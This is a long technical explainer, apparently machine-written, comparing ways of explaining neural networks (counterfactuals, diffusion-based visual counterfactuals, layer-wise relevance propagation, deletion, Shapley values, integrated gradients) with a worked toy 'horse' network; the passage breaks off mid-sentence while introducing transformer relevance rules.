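# Five Ways of Explaining a Neural Network Compared: Counterfactuals, Activation Maximisation, Relevance Propagation, Influence Functions and Natural-Language Explanations

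## What can be asked of a neural network's answer, and what makes an explanation good?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and no programmer writes down the rule that the network follows. Such networks classify photographs, assess loan applications and generate text. Anyone with access to the weights can repeat the calculation behind an answer, but for a large network that means billions of multiplications, and following them one by one explains very little. Researchers in explainability, which many also call interpretability, look for accounts that are short enough to read and still true of the network.

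An explanation of a neural network may be a changed input that would have received a different answer, a score for each part of the input, a picture of what one internal unit responds to, a list of influential training examples, or a sentence in plain English. These forms suit different questions, and they differ considerably in how much computing they need and how far anyone can trust them.

### What a network computes

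Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, begin with a single unit. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function g:

z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

a = g(z)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Perhaps the most common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

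Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum, which would limit what the network could compute. A single unit cannot compute "one or the other, but not both" for two inputs, but two hidden ReLU units and one output unit can. A classifier ends with one score for each possible answer, and the softmax function usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The computation from input to output is called the forward pass.

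Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classification, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more examples.

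The backward pass computes the gradient. It starts at the output and works back, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply local rates of change. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the function L = c(a + 2b), where a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2. The forward pass gives 2b = 2, then a + 2b = 5, then L = −10. In the backward pass, L changes by c = −2 for each unit of change in the sum a + 2b. It therefore changes at a rate of −2 with a and, because b is doubled in the sum, at a rate of −4 with b. Its rate of change with c is 5. One backward pass gives all three rates, and it would still take only one if there were a billion. The pass can also continue beyond the weights to the inputs, showing how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Several explanation methods depend on this.

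Language models add a little more structure. Their input is text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words), and their output is a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all of them use a design known as the transformer. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a series of additions to that vector, which they call the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it:

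new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward part consists of units much like the ones above. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that it has no privileged set of coordinates, because the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices to match. The seventeenth number in the stream is therefore no more likely to have a meaning of its own than any other direction in the space. This complicates any attempt to explain a model one component at a time, because it is not obvious what the components are.

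### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy example makes it possible to compare explanations with a function that anyone can work out on paper. It has two inputs, both between 0 and 1. The first, x1, is evidence of a horse's shape in a photograph, and the second, x2, is evidence of a photographer's tag in the corner. (The pairing comes from a real image classifier that focused on the copyright tag in pictures of horses, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts.) There are two hidden units and one output score, f:

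h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(2·x2 − x1)

f = h1 + h2

The answer is "horse" if f is above 2 and "not horse" otherwise. All the biases are zero. The weights into h1 are 1 and 1, the weights into h2 are −1 for the shape and 2 for the tag, and both weights into f are 1.

Take a photograph with a half-convincing horse shape and an unmistakable tag, so that the input is (0.5, 1). The forward pass runs as follows:

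h1 = ReLU(0.5 + 1) = 1.5

h2 = ReLU(2·1 − 0.5) = 1.5

f = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3

Since 3 is above 2, the answer is "horse". Both sums are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. On the input (1, 0.25), however, the sum inside h2 is −0.5, so ReLU sets the unit's activation to 0.

### Five questions about one answer

People may want different things from an explanation of the answer "horse". One person might want to know how far x1 or x2 would have to move before f dropped to 2 or below. Another might ask how much of the score of 3 came from the shape and how much from the tag. An engineer might ignore this photograph and ask what sort of input drives h2 as high as it will go. If the weight of 2 on the tag came from training, someone responsible for the data would want to know which photographs produced it. Most people would want the reason in words.

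| Question | Method | Form of the explanation | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| What change would alter the answer? | Counterfactual explanation | A changed input, close to the original | One answer |
| Which parts of the input does the answer rest on? | Relevance propagation and other attribution methods | A score for each input part | One answer |
| What does a unit or class respond to? | Activation maximisation | An input that makes its score as high as possible | A unit or class of the model |
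| Which training data shaped the behaviour? | Influence functions | A score for each training example | One answer, or a trait measured over many |
| What can be said about it in words? | Self-explanation; activation verbaliser | A text | Usually one answer or one activation |

The last column of the table often causes confusion. A counterfactual explanation or an attribution applies to one input and may not hold for another. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) warns that users tend to assume an explanation for one input also covers inputs that look similar to them. Activation maximisation has the opposite limitation. It shows what a unit such as h2 responds to in general, but not whether that unit mattered for a particular picture. Influence functions are usually applied to one output, but a training example acts through the weights, which every output shares,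 so an investigator can also ask which examples influenced a tendency across many inputs.

Explanations in words are the most varied group. A language model can write a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer, or researchers can train a separate language model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe another network's activation. The horse network cannot write, so an explanation in words would have to come from another source.

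The methods have more in common than their names suggest. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components. It finds that all three use the same techniques: removing or altering something and observing the effect, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to a complicated one. It argues that they differ mainly in perspective. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the results are not interchangeable. For example, a score for the tag in one photograph does not identify the training photographs that gave the tag its weight.

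### Compute, interpretability and faithfulness

This report compares the methods on three measures. The first is compute, the work needed to produce an explanation, which can be counted in forward passes, backward passes and, in the worst case, complete training runs. According to Zhang and colleagues, computing a gradient with respect to the input takes one or a few passes, while altering the input parts one at a time takes at least one forward pass per part. Measuring the effect of every training example directly requires retraining the model once per example.

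Interpretability is measured by the effort a reader has to spend on the explanation. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as this cognitive effort, though they concede that the formulas in use measure some form of size. How much effort is acceptable depends on the reader. In their example, a loan applicant needs a fairly short list of things to change, and every item on it has to work. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may prefer a long list with some errors, because she can rule out false leads but cannot recover those the list omits. Shorter explanations are often less accurate, since shortening an account of a complicated calculation usually means leaving some of the calculation out.

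Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define, and loose terminology in the literature makes it harder. Subhash and colleagues found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity. The most important distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can be either without being the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce similar ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect how the model they are supposed to explain reached its prediction.

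Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. The horse network is a milder case. If told that its answer for (0.5, 1) came from the shape of the animal, most people would agree because they would judge by shape themselves, but their agreement wouldn't show what the weights do.

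Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of judging an explanation by how well people perform with it, and illustrate the problem with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on.

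The most common way to test an explanation without relying on opinion is to intervene. An investigator changes the input or an internal activation, runs the forward pass again, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from the company Anthropic. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of its internals suggested that a feature representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the experiment could have shown it. One weakness is that the features belonged to a substitute model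 that imitated the original, although the changed answer came from the original.

Faithfulness in this sense is the degree to which an explanation predicts the results of interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter version for attribution methods. The scores must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on such interventions. The second condition addresses one of many problems with tests of faithfulness. If a test blanks out words and the model has never seen text with blanks in it, its output may change because the gap is unfamiliar, however important or unimportant the missing word is.

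A definition that includes a tolerance also makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods this way. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

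### Predicting the next answer

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the network's behaviour on changed inputs, so it involves both the explanation's relation to the network, which is faithfulness, and its relation to the reader, which is plausibility. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that the model would also answer that penguins can fly, and this can be tested by asking it.

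An explanation can be coherent and factually correct and still give readers the wrong idea of what a model will do. In one test case, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, with the explanation that people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no, although the explanation would lead readers to expect a yes.

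Chen and colleagues measure an explanation's precision and generality. Precision is the share of changed questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is the variety of those questions, calculated as one minus their average similarity. "Humans do not consume meat" applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it scores higher on generality, whether or not it is precise.

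An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still not help a person predict the network's answers. The raw weights are the standard example, because they determine every output but hardly anyone can read them. (The horse network is an exception, because it has so few weights that a reader can work out any answer by hand.) For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human has to make the predictions.

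A good prediction may owe nothing to the explanation, however. Someone who knows that the model answered "horse" once will often guess correctly that it will do so again for a similar picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have an observer, in their case another language model, predict each answer twice, without the explanation and then with it. They express the improvement as a fraction of the improvement that was possible:

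normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3. A negative value means the explanation misled the observer.

The result depends heavily on which changed inputs the experimenter picks. Mayne and colleagues object to tests that alter one feature at a time, because these miss how features combine. Inputs that differ too much from the original cause a different problem. In an example they borrow, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which even a faithful explanation of the hummingbird answer would not include.

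## What change to the input would change the answer?

Researchers use changed inputs to test explanations, but a changed input can also be an explanation. If a woman who earns £30,000 learns that a bank would have given her a loan on an income of £45,000, she knows something true about the bank's model without seeing its weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed finding such explanations automatically by searching for the smallest change to an input that produces the desired output.

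### The search for the nearest flip

The search minimises a sum of two terms:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is the squared gap between the network's output on x′ and y′, multiplied by λ. The second term is the distance between x′ and x. A larger λ puts more weight on reaching y′ relative to staying close to x, and the search raises λ in stages until the output is close enough to y′. The search can use the same gradient methods as training, with a forward and a backward pass at each step, but it adjusts the input and holds the weights fixed. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

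The horse network gave the photograph (0.5, 1) a score of 3, and any score of 2 or below means "not horse". Near this photograph both hidden units are active, so

f = (x1 + x2) + (2·x2 − x1) = 3·x2

The shape cancels out, so only a change to the tag can move the score. With the tag at 1, f is 3 for every value of x1 from 0 to 1, even when there is no horse shape at all. If the distance is the total change in x1 and x2, the search minimises λ·(3·x2 − 2)² + (1 − x2), which is smallest at x2 = 2/3 + 1/(18λ). With λ = 1, x2 falls to about 0.72 and f to 2.17, so the answer is still "horse". With λ = 10, f is 2.02. As λ grows, x2 approaches 2/3 and f approaches 2, where the answer flips.

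However, two-thirds of a tag may not correspond to any real photograph. If a tag can only be present or absent, x2 must be 0 or 1. The nearest counterfactual is then (0.5, 0), which has a score of 0.5, and the explanation is "remove the tag".

The result also depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, then asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Squared distance favours small changes spread over all the features, and it took no account of the fact that grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores. The authors recommend this instead:

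d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xk − x′k| / MADk

MADk is the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. Summing absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. With this distance, all five students kept their original grade averages. The counterfactuals changed their exam scores and, for the two black students, their race.

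### Changes that a person could make

An applicant can't act on advice to change her race, and the nearest counterfactual may be useless to her in other ways too. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several counterfactuals at once, so that at least one is likely to suit the person. Their method, DiCE, minimises

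average penalty for missing the target + λ1·(average distance from x) − λ2·(diversity)

DiCE measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, this is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if D is 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. DiCE also replaces the squared gap with a penalty that stops once the output is safely on the right side of the threshold, since a loan applicant only needs to get past the bank's threshold. A squared gap to a target of 1 would penalise any output short of certainty, which would lead to larger changes than necessary.

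Sparsity, meaning that few features change, is hard to include in a gradient search, so Mothilal and colleagues first find counterfactuals and then modify them to change fewer features. To keep the changes actionable, the user can set limits ("income cannot increase beyond 200,000") or list the features that may change. A final filter removes impossible combinations, such as gaining a degree while growing younger.

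These restrictions suit an applicant better than an auditor. A search that cannot change race gives more usable advice, but it can no longer show that a different race would have changed the outcome.

People subject to an automated decision may want to understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for all these purposes at a time when, on their reading, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave nobody a legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled that people are entitled to one. Its press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how a mobile operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the explanation must let the customer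 understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court said it "could in particular be appropriate" to state how far different data would have led to a different result, but did not require this counterfactual information. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A single counterfactual might not satisfy the duty anyway, because it does not show how the company used the data that the counterfactual leaves unchanged.

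### The same search finds adversarial examples

In photographs, the smallest change that flips a network's answer usually explains nothing. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gives a different answer. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a standard method for producing such images is "a counterfactual by a different name", since it also looks for the smallest change that flips the classification.

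Images are vulnerable to tiny changes because they contain so many numbers. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, discuss an attack that moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. Suppose the score changes by 0.01, on average, for each unit of change in one value. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction set by the gradient then shifts the score by about 4.9, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

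Such an image scores well on both terms of the objective, because the answer flips and the distance is tiny. But a person comparing the two pictures would see no difference, so they could learn nothing about what the network takes for a horse. Oueslati and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, that the changed image should look like a real one. Researchers call this plausibility, but realism is a clearer name, since a plausible explanation is one that convinces people.

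### Editing a photograph with a diffusion model

To keep the search among realistic images, most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to produce images by removing noise. They add noise to the original photograph, and the diffusion model then restores it while gradients from the classifier steer the restoration towards the target answer. DiME, published in 2022, was the first method to do this. Because the classifier was trained on clean images and may be unreliable on noisy ones, DiME reconstructs a clean image at every step, which takes considerable computation.

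Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, replace the repeated reconstruction with a related generator that predicts a clean image in one go. To make a classifier see a smile on an unsmiling face, FiRe works as follows:

1. It mixes the photograph with random noise, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4. This erases enough detail to leave room for changes.
2. Backward passes through the classifier show which pixels affect the "smiling" score most. FiRe selects the top 5%, keeps the largest connected patch of them and widens it slightly.
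3. It computes a loss that penalises the wrong answer and, more lightly, visible differences from the original. The gradient of this loss passes back through the generator to the noisy image, which FiRe then adjusts, but only inside the patches selected so far.
4. The generator turns the adjusted noisy image into a clean one. FiRe restores the original pixels outside the current patch, with a soft edge so that no seam shows.
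5. A forward pass through the classifier gives the new probability of "smiling". At 0.85 or more, FiRe stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

The loss keeps both terms of the original objective. The generator makes the changed input realistic, and the patches keep the change local.

Researchers score these methods on flip rate, closeness and realism. The flip rate is the share of edited images that receive the target answer. For faces, closeness can be measured by how similar a face-recognition network rates the original and edited images, or by how many attributes, such as age or hair colour, the edit alters. Realism is mostly measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of the edited images with those of real ones; a lower FID is better. The table gives Zeng and colleagues' results for smiles on CelebA, a collection of celebrity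 photographs. ACE starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines DiME's edits to the regions where the classifier is most sensitive.

| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity (higher is closer) | Attributes changed | FID (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 0.73 | 3.72 | 3.17 |
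| ACE | 97.6% | 0.87 | 2.94 | 1.27 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.71 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.69 |

Faces are an easier case because they all have a similar layout. Guo and colleagues also compared how well methods could turn sorrel horses into zebras for a general image classifier. MaskDiME flipped 99.7% of the classifier's answers while DiME flipped none, but MaskDiME's FID rose to 32.5. They warn that FID can be biased when much of the image is unchanged, and that there is no set of correct counterfactuals to compare the results with.

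The generator can also introduce changes that are irrelevant to the decision. Zeng and colleagues built a version of their method without the patches, which followed the usual path through changing noise levels. It flipped 90.3% of the answers on a set of higher-resolution faces, but altered the hair and background as well as the mouth. Someone comparing the original and altered pictures could easily conclude that the classifier judges smiles partly by hair.

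Realism doesn't rule out adversarial examples either. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's score can have local quirks even among realistic images. A search for the smallest change is likely to exploit these quirks and produce an image that reveals little about how the classifier behaves in general. They care more about whether a counterfactual exposes what the classifier uses than about how beautiful it is.

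In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They trained a second classifier from scratch to copy the first one's decisions, and counted a flip only if both classifiers changed their answer, since a quirk in one set of weights is unlikely to recur in another. The first classifier was trained to recognise blond hair using photographs in which hair colour almost always went with sex. Only 20% of DiME's counterfactuals and 26.5% of ACE's passed. On a simpler task with artificial squares, the figures were 6% and 0%. A method called SCE, which Bender and colleagues designed to smooth out such quirks, reached 92% on hair and 36% on squares. The check may favour SCE somewhat, because SCE searches using a retrained copy of the classifier. Still, a flip rate near 100% is little evidence that the edits are meaningful. Bender and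 Morik did not test MaskDiME or FiRe.

### Counterfactuals that language models write for themselves

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Earlier studies found that the edits models suggest usually do change the answer, but did not check whether those edits were close to the smallest that would. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

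Finding the smallest edit to a piece of free text that changes a model's answer is practically impossible, because there are too many candidates. The researchers avoided this problem by using three small prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had two to four features with a limited set of values, which gave between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases per task. They tested seven models on every case, so they knew exactly where each model's answers changed. They then asked each model for a counterfactual and tested it in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier answer could not influence the new one.

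When models were asked simply for a counterfactual, their edits nearly always changed the answer but were much larger than necessary. The edits from OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but on house prices they overshot the smallest edit that would have worked by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance. Asked what would take a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house available (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases, which is correct but almost completely uninformative.

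When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models mostly changed too little. On the income task, the average share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the share that matched a smallest possible edit rose only from 3% to 15%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues found that poor arithmetic could not explain the failures, since o3 always picked the nearest of four cases when asked. Unstable answers could not explain them either. When the income question was reworded 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the model's failed edits failed under every wording. Thirty samples of written reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B suggested a more likely cause. The model calculated distances correctly but reasoned about the boundary of some external classifier, without ever predicting its own answer. Explicit instructions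 to predict its own answers raised the share of successful edits only from 21% to 23%.

All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Among the seven, though, the more capable models did not clearly write better counterfactuals. Anyone can check a self-written counterfactual by giving the model the edited case in a new conversation, so there is little reason to rely on an unchecked one.

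### How much a flip proves

Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are "always truthful" to the model because they report its actual outputs, whereas many other explanations come from a simplified approximation of it. This is right in the narrow sense that one forward pass on the changed input proves the network gives a different answer there. Even an adversarial example passes that test. But readers usually also take a counterfactual to mean that the original answer depended on whatever changed.

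Many different edits can flip the same answer, and each shows only some of what the answer depends on. Bender and colleagues looked for several distinct ways to change a classifier's answer from "blond" to "not blond", and found one counterfactual with darker hair and another with a beard. Someone who saw only the first would have thought the classifier was sensible. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network clearly used it. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

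If an edit changes several things at once and the answer flips, an investigator can find out which changes mattered by undoing them one at a time and rerunning the network after each. For instance, if the edit added a smile to a face and removed some hair, she can restore the hair and see whether the answer stays flipped.

Even a complete set of counterfactuals may not reveal how the network reaches its answers. In the horse network, f is above 2 exactly when x2 is above 2/3, whatever the shape. A simpler network that computes 3·x2 and ignores the shape would give the same answer to every possible photograph, so it would have the same counterfactuals. But on the input (1, 0.25), the horse network's score is 1.25, of which the shape supplies 1, while the simpler network's score is 0.75.

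## Which parts of the input does the answer rest on?

An attribution gives each part of the input a share in the score, so it can distinguish the horse network from the simpler one with the same counterfactuals. The parts are pixels in a real photograph and tokens in a language model. Software usually displays the pixels' shares as a heatmap, a picture with strong colours where the shares are high.

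A weighted sum is easy to divide among its inputs because each input adds its own term. Hidden layers mix the inputs and apply nonlinear functions to the results, so dividing the score requires rules. The best-known set of rules is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score one layer at a time.

### Passing the score back

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and require every layer to hold the same total relevance:

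f = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the inputs

This is the conservation property. It doesn't settle how large each share should be. Bach and colleagues point out that one could divide a weighted sum according to the size of each term and ignore the signs. The total would be right, but every input would appear to support the answer, including those that counted against it. They therefore add a rule that follows the forward pass. If unit i has activation ai and feeds unit j through the weight wij, it contributes zij = ai·wij to the sum zj inside unit j. Unit j then passes back relevance in the same proportions:

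relevance from j to i = (zij / zj) · Rj

Rj is the relevance of unit j, and a unit's relevance is the sum of everything it receives from the units it feeds.

On the photograph (0.5, 1), the horse network's score of 3 is the sum of 1.5 from h1 and 1.5 from h2, so each hidden unit receives 1.5. The shape contributed 0.5 to h1 and the tag contributed 1, so h1 passes back (0.5, 1). The contributions to h2 were −0.5 and 2, so h2 passes back (−0.5, 2). The shape ends up with 0 and the tag with 3, and the total is still 3. (If a unit had a bias, the bias would take the fraction bj/zj of the relevance, and the inputs would no longer account for the whole score.)

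Gradient times input gives the same result. Near this photograph f = 3·x2, so the gradient is 0 for the shape and 3 for the tag, and multiplying by the inputs gives (0, 3). In a network of ReLU units, the basic rule always matches gradient times input. An active unit's activation equals zj, so dividing by zj cancels the activation that the layer above multiplied in. This leaves only the weights along each path, which are also multiplied together in the gradient.

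The gradient alone would be a poor attribution. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that the gradient measures how strongly a classifier reacts to a feature, whether or not the feature is present. For the photograph (0.5, 0), the gradient for the tag is 1 although there is no tag, and multiplying it by the input gives 0.

### Repairs to the basic rule

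The basic rule runs into trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives 10 and −9.9, so that zj is 0.1, and it has a relevance of 1 to pass back. The two inputs get 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues propose adding a small constant, ε, to the denominator (with a minus sign if zj is negative):

relevance from j to i = zij / (zj ± ε) · Rj

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 50 and −49.5 and now add up to 0.5, because the constant has absorbed half the relevance. In the horse network, applying the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 at both layers leaves the shape's relevance at 0 but lowers the tag's from 3 to 2.72.

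The gamma rule deals with noisy heatmaps, in which large positive and negative scores sit side by side. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it, and Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give it in this form:

relevance from j to i = ai·(wij + γ·wij⁺) / (sum of the same expression over all inputs to j) · Rj

Here wij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so γ increases positive weights and leaves negative ones unchanged. With γ = 0.25, the default in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the contributions to h2 become −0.5 and 2.5, and h2 passes back (−0.375, 1.875). Nothing changes in h1, where both weights are positive. The total is still 3, but the shape now has a small positive score of 0.125, and the tag has 2.875. As γ grows, the negative contributions' share shrinks towards zero and the result approaches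 (0.5, 2.5).

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) describes a serious problem with ignoring negative contributions in deep networks. If every contribution is positive, each unit divides its relevance into positive fractions that add up to one. Repeating this over many layers gradually erases where the relevance started. For example, a network might have two units per layer, each passing three-quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and a quarter to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, 75% of it is on the left after one layer, 51.6% after five and 50.05% after ten. Starting on the right gives almost the same division, so the heatmap for "horse" would look like the heatmap for "car".

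Sixt and colleagues proved this convergence for rules of that kind. They also sent random relevance vectors back through image classifiers and measured how quickly the vectors converged on the same direction. In seven of the eight families of methods they examined, all except DeepLIFT, some versions gave explanations that did not depend on the weights of later layers. The criticism does not apply to the basic rule in ReLU networks, because the gradient depends on every layer.

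People often mix the rules across layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule in the final layer of a tissue classifier and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately. The gamma rule is also common in the layers nearest the input. Mixing may produce a clearer picture, but that only makes the explanation more plausible, and each choice of rule changes the scores.

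### Deletion and Shapley values give other numbers

Removing part of the input and running the network again seems a more direct way to measure how much that part matters. The horse network's score is still 3 without the shape but falls to 0.5 without the tag. Deleting each input alone therefore assigns 0 to the shape and 2.5 to the tag, with half a point of the score assigned to neither.

The tag's relevance of 3 suggests that removing the tag would lower the score to 0. The actual score differs because of h2. On the original photograph, h2 computes 2·x2 − x1, and LRP divides the score as if that formula held everywhere. Without the tag, the formula would give −0.5, but ReLU outputs 0 instead.

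Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. If the shape comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.5, and the tag then adds 2.5. If the tag comes first, it adds 3, and the shape adds nothing because its effects on h1 and h2 cancel. The averages are 0.25 for the shape and 2.75 for the tag, which add up to the full score of 3.

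| Method | Shape | Tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| LRP, gamma rule with γ = 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.875 | 3 |
| Deleting each input alone | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3 |

These answers are all correct, but they measure different things. LRP divides the score according to the calculation the network made, deletion measures how the score changes when one part is removed and the rest stay, and Shapley values average a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts. An input with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, which is far too many to test for a photograph or a page of text. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, therefore estimates Shapley values, often from a sample of combinations.

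Integrated gradients, published the same year by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, compares the input with a chosen baseline. For each part of the input, it averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies that average by the change in the part. From the baseline (0, 0), both hidden units are active along the whole line, so the result is again (0, 3). From (1, 0), a perfect horse shape without a tag, h2 switches on only two-fifths of the way along. The shape gets −0.2 and the tag 2.2, which add up to the difference of 2 between the two scores. Choosing a baseline is therefore part of specifying the question. Deletion involves a similar choice, since something has to replace the missing part.

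### What transformers required

The original rules cover weighted sums followed by simple functions, but transformers contain other operations. In attention, the model compares a query vector at one token position with the key vector at every position it can attend to. Softmax turns the results into attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. The comparison and the weighted sum both multiply together quantities that depend on the input.

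Products break conservation under gradient times input. If a network multiplies 2 by 3, that method gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, halves the relevance, so that each factor gets 3. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, also set out its rule for softmax. If Z is an attention score before softmax, A is the weight after it and RA is that weight's relevance, then

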